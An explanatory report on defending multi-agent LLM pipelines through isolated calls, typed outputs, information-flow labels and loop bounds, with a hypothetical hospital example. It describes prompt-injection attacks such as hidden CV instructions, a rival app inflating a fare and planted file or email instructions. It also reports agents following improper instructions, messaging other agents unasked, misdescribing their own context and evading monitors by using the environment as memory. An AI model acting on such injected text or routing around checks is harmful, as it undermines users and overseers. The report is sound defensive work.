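# Capability-limited multi-agent LLM pipelines: isolated calls, typed outputs and loop prevention

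## What these pipelines are and what they are meant to prevent

A capability-limited multi-agent pipeline is a software system that gives work to several language-model agents and restricts, from outside the models, what each agent can read, return and trigger. "Limited" refers only to these restrictions; the models themselves may be as capable as any on the market. Builders use the restrictions to stop agents from passing text to one another, blending their answers, making the most important decisions, or triggering one another endlessly. The approach is a family of techniques from computer security, software engineering and AI safety research, with no single founding paper.

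### Calls, agents, tools and orchestrators

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. Each request to the model is a *call*, which takes one prompt and returns one output. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides the prompt into an instruction about how the model should behave, context such as earlier turns of a conversation, and the task. The whole prompt must fit into the *context window*, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. By default the model keeps nothing between calls, so a chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the program around it pastes the earlier turns into each new prompt. Whoever assembles the prompt therefore controls most of the information available to the model.

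A model can only produce text. To do anything else it needs *tools*, which are functions that, for example, search a database or send an email. The model outputs a request naming the tool and its parameters, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result usually goes into another prompt. Only the software holds the passwords and can carry out the action.

The word *agent* has no settled meaning. Weber notes that some authors require an agent to use tools, while others require it to plan or to control the flow of work to some degree. Weber counts any component that takes a prompt and gives a response as an agent. In this report, an agent is a language model with a role, inputs and possibly tools, which runs through one or more calls. The *orchestrator* is the part of the system that determines which call runs next and what that call receives. It may be ordinary code or another model.

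In a conventional workflow, a programmer sets the sequence of steps and a model fills in some of them. In many multi-agent systems, a model also decides the sequence. Weber describes a manager agent that splits a task into parts and writes the prompts for worker agents. Another agent may then combine their results. In a more elaborate version, the workers send back feedback, and the manager revises its plan and delegates again until it has the result it wants. In a "reason-and-act" loop, one agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls until its own output marks the task as complete, and its tools can include other agents. In both the manager and reason-and-act designs, a model determines how many calls a task takes. A few systems have no central controller, and their agents coordinate through a shared board, votes or auctions.

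In an ordinary multi-agent system, agents constantly read one another's text, and one agent's text often serves as another's instructions. Agents can also find such channels without being asked to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI revised the scenario repeatedly to provoke the behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But in internal testing OpenAI also noticed agents communicating with other agents of the same user, which its measurements do not cover. If two agents can write to the same place, a diagram with no arrow between them is therefore weak evidence that they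 are isolated.

### A hospital safety office

In a hypothetical example, a hospital safety office receives 200 free-text incident reports a day from staff, patients and visitors. It runs four checks on each report, using one LLM call per check, for a total of 800 calls a day. One check assigns the report to one of 12 categories. The other three give yes/no answers on whether a patient was harmed, whether equipment failed and whether the report names a member of staff. The office has enough people to read only 120 reports a day, so it needs a way to choose which 80 will go unread on the day they arrive.

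*Chaining* occurs when one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input. For example, the orchestrator might paste the category agent's answer, "fall, no injury", into the prompt for the harm question. The harm agent's input then contains both the report and the category agent's answer. If the category agent missed a line about a fractured wrist, the harm agent is more likely to miss it too, so the office no longer has two independent readings of the report.

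*Merging* combines several agents' outputs into one by a vote, an average or a written synthesis. If a fifth agent condensed the four answers into "routine equipment fault", the "yes" on patient harm would be lost before a person could see it.

The office might instead show all four answers but list the reports in the order their checks finish. Short reports tend to finish first. Staff start at the top and stop at 120, so the unread 80 are mostly the longest reports, which may well describe the most serious events. This is *implicit prioritisation*, an order of importance that the system produces without a declared rule.

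Finally, suppose an agent has a tool for filing follow-up reports when something looks unclear. Each follow-up lands in the same inbox and sets off four more calls. That inbox is a *feedback path*, a route by which an output can cause or shape a later call of the same kind. If each report, including follow-ups, leads to half a follow-up on average, 200 reports become 400, and if each leads to one, the process never stops. The loop can also reinforce the agent's suspicion, because the follow-up contains that suspicion and the next call treats it as something a witness reported.

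### Prompt injection

All of those failures can happen without an attacker, but an attacker makes some of them much worse through *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. In the hospital, a visitor with something to hide could address a sentence to the model, hoping to change its answer on patient harm to "no".

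The comparison in that title is with an old attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, and may never have one, because they predict what comes next in a single stream of text. He advises assuming that attackers can confuse the model and limiting the damage with safeguards in ordinary code. He also passes on a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a call that reads a visitor's report should be able to do no more than the visitor could.

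Training has made prompt injection harder. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates that 15 attempts per scenario yield at least one success 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A visitor who files one report a day would still make 15 attempts in about two weeks. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and tool use, so the figure does not apply directly to a yes/no check on a report. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses 6,000 attempts that all failed and accepts that training appears effective. He still would not deploy a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes a widely used list of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June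 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Hostile input and human judgement

The limits are meant to contain hostile input and to keep judgement with people. The second reason would hold even if no input were hostile and every model behaved well. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, explains the trade-off using driverless taxis. A rider gives a destination and the vehicle works out how to get there, because no rider could specify every turn of the wheel in advance. That autonomy reduces human control even when nobody is attacking the system.

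These two reasons can call for different limits. If an office let only category labels pass between its agents, an attacker would have almost no way to influence them, but the office could still sort its reports by a rule that nobody chose. An office that accepts reports only from a few trusted staff has little to fear from injection, but a written synthesis would still replace four separate answers that a person could have weighed with a model's judgement. Roughly, the ban on chaining mainly guards against attackers and spreading errors, while the bans on merging and implicit prioritisation mostly protect the role of the people reading. Bounds on loops serve both purposes.

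An obvious objection is that people want agents for their autonomy, and that a system without it loses much of their value. This seems right for some tasks. According to the working paper, a driverless vehicle must make split-second decisions, with no time to consult anyone. How much is lost depends on whether people can specify the task in advance and have time to look at the results. The hospital office knows its four questions beforehand and doesn't need the answers within a second, so it loses little. An office that wanted agents to investigate the causes of incidents, following leads from one file to the next, would lose much more.

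### Where the techniques come from

Splitting a system so that its exposed part has little power is an idea much older than language models. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in securely to remote computers. Before their change, the code that handled network traffic ran with full control of the machine, so one programming error could give an attacker the same control. They divided the work between two processes. An unprivileged process handles network traffic and cannot access the file system until the user has logged in. A privileged process, the monitor, performs the few operations that require privileges, and only on request. For example, the unprivileged process can request a digital signature but cannot obtain the signing key. The monitor checks each request against a table of what it permits at that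 stage of the login, and ends the session if the request is not in the table.

An attacker who takes over the exposed process can make requests from a short list and do little else. Provos and colleagues report that the design prevents several flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that nobody knew of when they built it. They based it on the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. They also warned that the interface between the two processes can itself be attacked. They did not address attacks that only exhaust resources, which matter more in a pipeline where every request requires a model call.

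Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a comparable split for language models. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A *privileged* model has the tools and never sees that text. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, mediates between them. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a label. The privileged model then requests a summary of the text stored under that label. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores under a second label and displays to the user. The privileged model handles only the labels. Each label is an *opaque reference*, meaning that its holder can pass it on but cannot read what it stands for.

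Willison allowed one exception, which happens to fit the hospital's category check. If the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories, software can confirm that the output is one of them and pass it on safely. Free text gets no such exemption, because an injected instruction can survive in a model's output and reach the next model in the chain. He was frank about the costs and called the solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software, a single slip that leaks text to the privileged model undoes the protection, and the displayed text can still deceive the user. (He later noted that CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, addresses a flaw in the pattern.)

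AI safety researchers came to similar structures from a different worry, that a single powerful agent would make and carry out plans in pursuit of its own goals. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler suggested organising AI systems more like an agency with separate roles, an arrangement called a *role architecture*. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out limited pieces of work, while people direct and revise the whole. Tasks have limits on time and budget, and can be episodic, meaning that each one starts fresh and ends. One commenter described these in engineering terms as short sessions that take input, compute an output and clear their temporary variables. Drexler stresses that dividing the labour does not require weaker models, since a highly capable model could fill any of the roles.

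Readers of the proposal doubted that such an agency would be fast enough. One argued that well-behaved parts do not guarantee a well-behaved whole, because the parts would still face pressure to win larger budgets, for example. Drexler's scheme is also less restrictive than the hospital's, because it allows chaining: its critic models read other models' proposals.

*Stopping unaligned LLMs is easy!*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, makes an optimistic case for what separation can achieve by itself, though its author calls the idea tentative. It assumes that one pass through a model is never superintelligent, that models carry no state from one pass to the next, and that any dangerous behaviour of the whole system shows up in the output of some part. If these hold, a dangerous plan would have to appear in plain text before another part of the system could use it. A simpler model could check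 each output before the system passed it on, and stop the system if an output failed the check.

One commenter replied that all three assumptions are false. Developers already add memory to models in several ways, and detecting "unaligned behaviour" in text is an unsolved problem. The commenter's most useful point for builders is that a model can use its environment as memory. In reply to a related objection, the author said that tools also work through text, which a checker can inspect. That helps only if the checker covers every route and can recognise what is wrong. In the hospital, a call may keep nothing when it ends, but a later call will read its answer if the answer goes into the incident database and a nurse copies it into a new report the next morning.

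## Deciding what to forbid and drawing the permitted flows

When the nurse copies an answer into a new report, text passes between two calls that the software keeps apart. A builder can look for routes like this by drawing the system as a directed graph. Its nodes are the calls, the places that store text, and the people who read or write it. A one-way arrow joins two nodes when something can pass from the first to the second.

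In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) list flows that a diagram can start with: users send queries to agents, tools and databases return text to agents, and agents call tools or message one another. They apply the principle of least privilege to agents, but acknowledge that the minimum a user's request needs is often unknown in advance. The hospital office knows that each report needs four calls and no tools, so it can forbid everything else, which is easier to enforce than a list of bad behaviours.

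The hospital's graph starts with the people who file reports. An arrow runs from them to a store of reports, and arrows run from that store to each of four kinds of call (category, harm, equipment and staff name). Each call also receives a fixed instruction that the office wrote, and writes to its own column in a table of answers. Ordinary code reads the table and the reports and shows both to the staff on a screen. No arrow runs from the table of answers to any call, or from any call to the store of reports.

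Each node here stands for a kind of call, not a single call. A call can only read text that already exists, so a graph of the day's 800 individual calls could never contain a cycle. If follow-up reports kept triggering new calls all night, that graph would only grow longer. In a graph of kinds, the same follow-ups appear as an arrow back into the store of reports.

### The prohibitions as graph properties

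"No chaining" means that no directed path, direct or indirect, leads from one agent's output to another agent's prompt. If the category call saves its answer in a database that the harm call reads, the answer still reaches the harm call, even though no arrow joins the two calls directly.

"No merging" means no generating node receives the outputs of several agents. A generating node, such as a model that writes a summary or code that takes a majority vote, produces new content from what it receives. Code that places four answers side by side is not a generating node, because the reader can still see all four. "No loops" means the graph contains no directed cycle.

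These properties overlap. A model that condensed the four answers would already break the ban on chaining, so the ban on merging mainly adds a limit on ordinary code. A cycle through two agents is also a chain, but an agent whose output returns only to itself passes no text to any other agent, so loops need their own rule.

If the rules also covered routes through people, nobody who had read an answer could file a report. It seems more workable to require the properties only of the automated part of the graph and to mark every arrow that leads from a person back into it. In the hospital, that means one marked arrow from the staff to the store of reports.

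The graph alone cannot prevent prioritisation, because two offices with identical graphs can treat their reports differently. One might list reports by arrival time and the other by which checks finished first. Or the harm call might return only "yes" in one office but add a comment on severity in the other, along the same arrow. The office therefore needs a separate rule about what outputs may express. For example, the harm call may return "yes" or "no" but no score, rank or comment, and the screen must list reports in an order the office has declared.

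### What a call reads and whether it runs

So far the arrows show *data flow*, meaning what each call reads. *Control flow* determines whether and when a call runs. Suppose the office saves money by skipping the harm check on any report that the category call labels "paperwork". The harm call never reads the label, so the graph has no arrow from the category call to the harm call. But anyone who can get an injury report labelled "paperwork" can stop the harm check from running on it.

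Information can also leak when something doesn't happen. For example, a reader who sees a blank in the harm column can work out the category. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap of this kind in CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design mentioned earlier. CaMeL tracks secrets through the branch of a program that runs, but doesn't record when a secret causes a branch to be skipped.

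A complete drawing therefore needs a second kind of arrow for control. In the hospital, every control arrow starts at the arrival of a report, never at an answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task *data independent* if one fixed sequence of actions can solve it whatever the data contain. The hospital's checks are data independent because the same four calls run on every report.

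Many tasks can't be done with steps fixed in advance. Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work with planted prompt injections. The next step depended on what the agent had read in only 5% of the email-and-calendar tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the messaging tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

### Noninterference

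The graph properties are meant to ensure *noninterference*, which means that changing agent A's input does not change agent B's input. More exactly, let p(x, r) be the prompt that B receives when A's input is x and everything else, including any random choices, is r. Noninterference holds if p(x, r) = p(x′, r) for every x, x′ and r. A stricter version also requires B to run in both cases, and at the same time in each.

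In the hospital, an engineer could give the category call a different report while the harm call keeps the original. The harm call's prompt should not change by a single character (a later section covers testing this). If the graph is complete and has no path from the category call to the harm call, noninterference follows.

The two calls' mistakes can still be correlated, because both calls read the same report and a confusing sentence or an injected instruction in it can mislead both. Noninterference only ensures that one call's mistake does not reach the other call's prompt.

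Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove a form of noninterference for a whole programming language, LLMbda. The language lets a program copy a conversation, use the copy for one question and then discard it. Every value has a label recording where it came from, and every step of the program passes the labels on. Because model outputs are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes rather than single runs. Like most such theorems, it permits a small leak through whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

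### Labels that travel with the data

The hospital office can leave out the arrows it does not want, but an email assistant can't, because it has to read messages from strangers and then act. *Information-flow control* lets data pass while tracking where it has been. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, is an example of this approach.

Each piece of data gets two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists who may read it. *SPA* (2026) explains the two old rules behind these labels: sensitive data should not reach unauthorised destinations, and untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require more trustworthy inputs. The first rule matters even without an attacker because, as *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) points out, each added agent is one more party that a private value can reach.

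When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels, which keeps the restrictions of both. Combining trusted and untrusted data therefore produces untrusted data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. A model's output gets the join of the labels on everything in its prompt, because nobody can reliably trace which parts of the prompt shaped the answer.

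Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One policy in FIDES allows a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted. Another allows a message to be sent only if all its recipients have permission to read its contents.

With joins alone, a single email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this with a version of Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

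1. The planning model requests the emails. FIDES stores their untrusted contents in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, an opaque reference.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails request a meeting, and restricts the output to true or false.
3. The planner reads that answer. Its label records that it is untrusted but also that it is a true/false value, so a policy can accept it on the grounds that it carries at most one bit of information.
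4. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a second variable, and passes that variable's name to the calendar tool.

The planner never reads the emails, so a hostile email could not make it choose a different tool. The email could still cause a meeting to be scheduled on the wrong day.

Costa and colleagues found that no attack in AgentDojo succeeded with the policy checks on, compared with 152 successes against a basic planner without checks. The checks also reduced task completion. Using GPT-4o, a model now well out of date, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks without attacks, depending on the suite, while the unprotected planner completed 70% to 99%. The gap was smaller with a stronger model. The tested version did not enforce restricted output types, so these figures are not evidence about the true/false exemption in step 3.

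FIDES also guarantees less than noninterference. Costa and colleagues themselves claim only *explicit secrecy*, which covers the direct movement of data, although Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for one fixed loop. An observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order, and the FIDES model does not cover timing. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for a general assistant. The hospital's steps never depend on an answer, so the office can have noninterference while giving up almost nothing.

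Another problem is *label creep*. Labels only ever become stricter, so more and more of the system becomes restricted over a long task. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using randomly generated tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, divided among agents in different arrangements. No arrangement eliminated label creep. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, the share of calls restricted was about five percentage points higher with everything routed through a central orchestrator than with direct connections. Using more agents reduced the spread of restrictions, but in well-connected systems the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

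The simulation used no language model and assumed that agents retain everything they have handled. Calls that start fresh would not accumulate labels this way, which is a reason to isolate them.

A person can also lower a label. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extended FIDES so that the agent can ask the user to endorse a document as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, the new design cut human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. But they counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve, so the result is weak evidence of whether users would notice a hostile document. An endorsement also lets in all of the document's text at once.

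### Edges that designers miss

Labels and graphs cover only the routes that somebody has drawn. The following routes are easy to leave out.

| Route | How it could connect two of the hospital's calls |
|---|---|
| Retries | The software reruns the harm check until its answer is consistent with the category. |
| Error messages | The software rejects an answer and quotes it in the error text of another call's prompt. |
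| Shared memory | A software library resends the conversation about the last report along with the new one. |
| Logs | A call with a search tool finds earlier answers in the system's log. |
| Tool side effects | One call adds a note to a patient's record and another call looks up that record. |
| Timing | A slow category check uses up the time limit, so the harm check never runs. |
| Staff pasting text | A nurse copies an answer into a new report. |

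Retries can leak secrets because they usually run outside the guarded part of the system. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking ran inside an ordinary retry loop that was itself untracked. Whether the security policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so each attempt could reveal one bit of it, and the loop allowed enough attempts to reveal all of it.

Memory is just as easy to miss. Chatbot software pastes earlier turns into each new prompt, which returns an agent's own outputs to it. When the history grows too long, another model may summarise it, which adds a further arrow. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, William Waites (2026) triggered such a summary and asked the agent about it. The agent described the summary accurately but insisted that no summarising had happened. A builder who wants to know what reached a call should therefore record the actual prompt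 rather than ask the agent.

Costa and colleagues' model suggests a way to map tool side effects. The designer lists everything each tool may read or write, then draws an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first writes something the second reads. The same lists can cover logs, databases and caches.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, adds that text can be safe when it enters a system but become harmful later, as it gains reach, persistence or authority. It also notes that a defence can act only on what it can observe and control. The software can't detect the nurse's copying unless the reporting form records it, for instance in a separate field for text from earlier answers.

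### Checking a graph before it runs

A whiteboard diagram soon stops matching the software. *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination* (Waites, 2026) presents *plumbing*, a programming language in which the graph is the program. The builder declares each agent, the types of message it accepts and returns, and the channels between agents. A compiler checks that the parts fit together before any model runs.

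The language has a few basic operations for connecting agents. "Copy" sends the same message to two places, and "barrier" waits for one message from each of two channels and pairs them up. The hospital could copy each report to its four agents and use barriers to collect the answers, all of which would survive intact. (The language also has an operation called "merge", but this only interleaves messages on one channel and does not blend them.)

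Waites's main example is a system for writing cover letters. A composer drafts a letter from source documents, a checker compares the draft with those documents, and a critic that must not see the documents judges whether the letter is persuasive. Waites writes that the types enforce this separation, but they remove only the direct arrow from the documents to the critic. Information from the documents can still reach the critic through the message it receives, which includes the draft and a free-text comment from the checker, both written by agents that have read the documents.

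*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a related system that withholds the documents from its critic by giving it no tool to fetch them. This is more reliable than telling the critic not to look, since a model can ignore an instruction. Over 474 small writing tasks, the system's checker classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. This shows the checker was active, but Waites had no comparison system without the separation and so could not measure what the separation contributed.

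According to the project's documentation, quantumsoftwarelab's *Plumbing*, the checks catch mismatched connections and references to parts that do not exist before a run, and reject messages of the wrong shape during it. If the builder has declared an order for an exchange, such as "send, wait for a reply, then finish", the compiler builds that order into the graph.

The checks do not establish that an answer is true or that a program will stop. The language does not isolate secrets between the processes it starts, and it allows loops on purpose, such as the two in the cover-letter system. A program could therefore pass every check and still break all of the hospital's rules. However, other software can read the graph, so a builder could add a search for forbidden paths (and for cycles, which a later section covers). This search would still miss any route the program does not declare, such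 as two agents whose tools write to the same file.

### Whether a task suits these limits

Some tasks may not work under these limits, so before building the pipeline it is worth checking whether each agent can do its part without knowing the others' answers, whether someone can list the possible answers in advance, and whether a person has time to combine them.

The hospital's four checks meet the first two criteria. They meet the third only for the 120 reports that staff can read in a day, and the other 80 need a declared rule. A check for whether two reports describe the same event would be a poor fit, because no call could answer it from a single report and comparing every pair among 200 reports would take 19,900 calls a day.

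Some tasks fail on the first count. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (2026), Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir divided the clues to a logic puzzle among three agents. The puzzle was about four houses and their owners, colours, pets and drinks. One agent knew that David does not live in the first house. Together with what every agent knew about Bob and Carol, this meant that Alice lives there. Only a different agent knew that Alice's house is red. No agent could solve the puzzle alone. A language-model planner chose which agent to ask next, and a shared memory stored the remaining possibilities.

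When the three agents were language models, the system solved the puzzle with both prompting styles tested, but the agents did not always keep to their own clues. Osama and colleagues replayed each deduction and checked whether that agent's clues justified it. They found that 89% of deductions passed with clues in ordinary language and 81% with clues in a formal notation. When they replaced the agents with rule-bound solvers, every deduction passed, but the system made progress in only five rounds and stalled after 31.

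They suggest that the language models may have succeeded partly by overstepping their roles. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small puzzle and a handful of runs, and an unjustified deduction might just be a lucky guess. Strict agents also solved the puzzle in a version with extra checks on the planner's steps. But every version used the shared memory to carry each agent's deductions to the others, and the hospital office forbids that kind of chaining.

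## Isolating each call and limiting what it sees

The hospital office can prevent its agents from sharing deductions by having ordinary code build every prompt from scratch. *Context scoping* means giving each call only the text and tools that its task needs. It takes four steps:

1. Start a new conversation for every report and every question.
2. Copy in only the fields on a written list for that question.
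3. Attach only the tools that the question requires, which may be none.
4. Save the answer and discard the conversation.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks* recommends a similar design. Each agent has one function, explicitly stated inputs, a small set of tools and its own execution environment. AWS reasons that a model's output is partly unpredictable, so a narrower job makes unexpected results less likely. It also recommends that code check each input before it reaches the model and reject anything out of scope. In the hospital, this check could catch an empty report or an attached spreadsheet.

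### One report, four prompts

Suppose report 117 reads: "Patient slipped by bed 4. Hoist battery was flat. Wrist swollen, sent for X-ray. Told Okafor." The database also holds the reporter's name, the patient's number, the ward and links to earlier reports. The office's field lists might look like this:

| Call | Contents of the prompt | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Instruction, 12 category names, report text | None |
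| Harm | Instruction, report text | None |
| Equipment | Instruction, report text | None |
| Staff name | Instruction, report text, list of staff on the ward | None |

The staff-name call needs the extra list because nothing in the report shows whether Okafor is a nurse or the patient's daughter. The list comes from the personnel system, so the call still doesn't depend on another agent's output. The other calls don't need the list, and none of the four needs the patient's number.

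A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes new fields by default. If an engineer later adds a column for the previous day's answers, a list of forbidden fields lets it through until somebody updates the list.

After the harm call returns "yes", the software saves that answer and discards the conversation. It can keep a copy of the exact prompt for auditors where no call can read it. The call for report 118 then starts with an empty context. A retry on report 117 also starts with an empty context and gets the same fields again, without the failed answer.

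Asking all four questions in one call could cost the office less, since the model would read each report once instead of four times, but earlier answers would then influence later ones. A model generates its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. If it had just written "fall, no injury" as the category, that phrase would be in its context when it answered the harm question.

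### Many short contexts or one long one

Putting many reports into one call would be cheaper still, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on batches of 5 to 80 tasks that mixed finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating drug doses. It compared a single agent that received the whole batch and all the tools with an orchestrator that sent each task to a separate worker with one tool.

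Across four models, the isolated workers answered 90.6% of tasks correctly in batches of 5 and 65.3% in batches of 80, while the single agent fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. With GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four, both designs scored 96% in the smallest batches, but at 80 tasks the workers scored 91.4% and the single agent 33.9%. The single agent used 3.9 million tokens on a batch of 80, about 65 times as many as the workers. The workers took about three times as long as the single agent on five tasks, but little more than a third as long on 80.

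The models were small or old even when the study appeared, so the size of the gap may not hold for current models. Some large single-agent batches on the two weakest models returned no valid output, which makes the comparison less reliable. The designs also differed in two ways at once, because each worker had both a shorter context and fewer tools.

The workers' own decline is a little odd, because a worker with one task should do equally well whether 4 or 79 other tasks are waiting. Perhaps the orchestrator made more mistakes as the list grew, since it received the whole list. The hospital's orchestrator is ordinary code and would not have that problem.

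These results support short contexts more than multiple agents. One agent that started afresh for each task might have done just as well. Other clinical evidence is less favourable to agents. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites a benchmark in which general clinical agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens for accuracy gains of 0.5% to 8.9%, none statistically significant.

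### Map-reduce and context minimisation

Short contexts also limit how far an attack can spread. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In *map-reduce*, one of the paper's six patterns, a separate call processes each document in the "map" step, and the "reduce" step combines the results.

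Their example is an agent that finds this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. If one agent read all the files in a single context, an instruction hidden in one file could make it collect private documents and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, each file gets its own call, which has no tools and returns only whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a hidden instruction makes the call count the file as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by planting an actual invoice.

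The reduce step can be ordinary code, using operations that tolerate tampering with a few inputs. It can also be a model with tools, as long as the map step's outputs are too restricted to carry an instruction. The hospital uses ordinary code, which only puts the four answers in a table.

*Context minimisation* deals with hostile text in the user's own request. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model first translates the request into a database query. The software then removes the customer's message from the context, so the model writes its reply from the query results without the instruction. This works only if the query doesn't contain the instruction too, which it may if the model can copy free text into it.

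The hospital's calls have only one turn, so there is nothing to remove. If the office later adds a plain-language search of old reports, this pattern could keep a staff member's wording out of later steps.

### Isolating whole applications

Some assistants let users install apps from many developers, and they often load every app's instructions into one context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) instead runs each app in a separate process, called a *spoke*, with its own model instance and memory. A central *hub* chooses an app for each request and, with the user's permission, passes it the data it needs. Apps can send requests to one another only through the hub and in formats declared beforehand. Ordinary code relays all the messages, so an injected instruction cannot take control of the relay.

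In one test, a user wanted the cheaper of two rides. One ride-hailing app instructed the model to add $10 to its rival's fare. This worked when both apps shared a context but failed in IsolateGPT, where the instruction never reached the rival's spoke. Apps can also interfere with each other by accident. When Wu and colleagues installed a fiction-writing app alongside a symptom checker, the shared-context system answered a question about fatigue and pain with a mixture of story and diagnosis, while IsolateGPT used only the symptom checker.

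Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the shared-context system. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, and each request carried a warning. Those attacks would still succeed if the user clicked "allow", and Wu and colleagues did not test how real users would respond. The experiments used GPT-4, so the attack rates are weak evidence about current models.

On benchmark tasks that used apps, IsolateGPT was as accurate as the shared-context system. It added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of queries, but queries that used several apps averaged 65 seconds instead of 30. On a sample of queries, it cost 1.85 times as much.

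IsolateGPT is less strict than the hospital's design in two ways. Spokes keep their memory between requests, and an extra spoke with no app of its own reads both fares to compare them. IsolateGPT is designed to contain an attack within one app while still letting apps cooperate.

### Masking the untrusted parts of a web page

Web pages are harder to divide than apps because a site's own buttons and strangers' comments appear on the same screen. But the code behind a page usually shows where the comments are. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses this structure to replace each untrusted region with a labelled placeholder, such as "merchant-name:3", before an agent sees the page. The agent can still see the layout, the menus and the site's own text.

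If the agent needs information from a hidden region, it sends a quarantined model the region's label, a question and the type of answer it wants, such as yes/no or a date. The quarantined model reads that region in a fresh context and writes brief reasoning before its answer. The software discards the reasoning and passes on the answer only if it fits the requested type. The agent can ask at most five questions about each region and offer at most ten options in a multiple-choice question. These caps make it hard to extract hidden text letter by letter.

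Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a shop, a forum and an email service, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half the tasks needed only trusted content, such as filtering a shop's products by size, and half needed hidden content, such as finding how much the user had sent to a particular person. Three agents (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did about as well with masking as without it on both halves. Masking raised the typical cost per task by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to look through.

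They also used 41 kinds of task from WebArena, a benchmark that includes a working copy of the code-hosting site GitLab. The agents still completed most of them, but declared four kinds impossible because these required free text, such as a contributor's name or email address, from a hidden region. When the software allowed the quarantined model to return text that a user had approved, the agents did as well as they had without masking.

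The researchers tested masking against an existing set of 12 attacks, which they strengthened because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The attacks tried to make the agent do things like delete a project. Against Claude Sonnet 4, they succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a defensive prompt, and never with masking. A test this small would prove little by itself, but the result follows from the design, because the agent never received the attacker's text.

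That guarantee assumes the site's owner is honest and every untrusted region is labelled correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled one region as trusted, attacks succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 17% without a defence, but the margins of error overlap.

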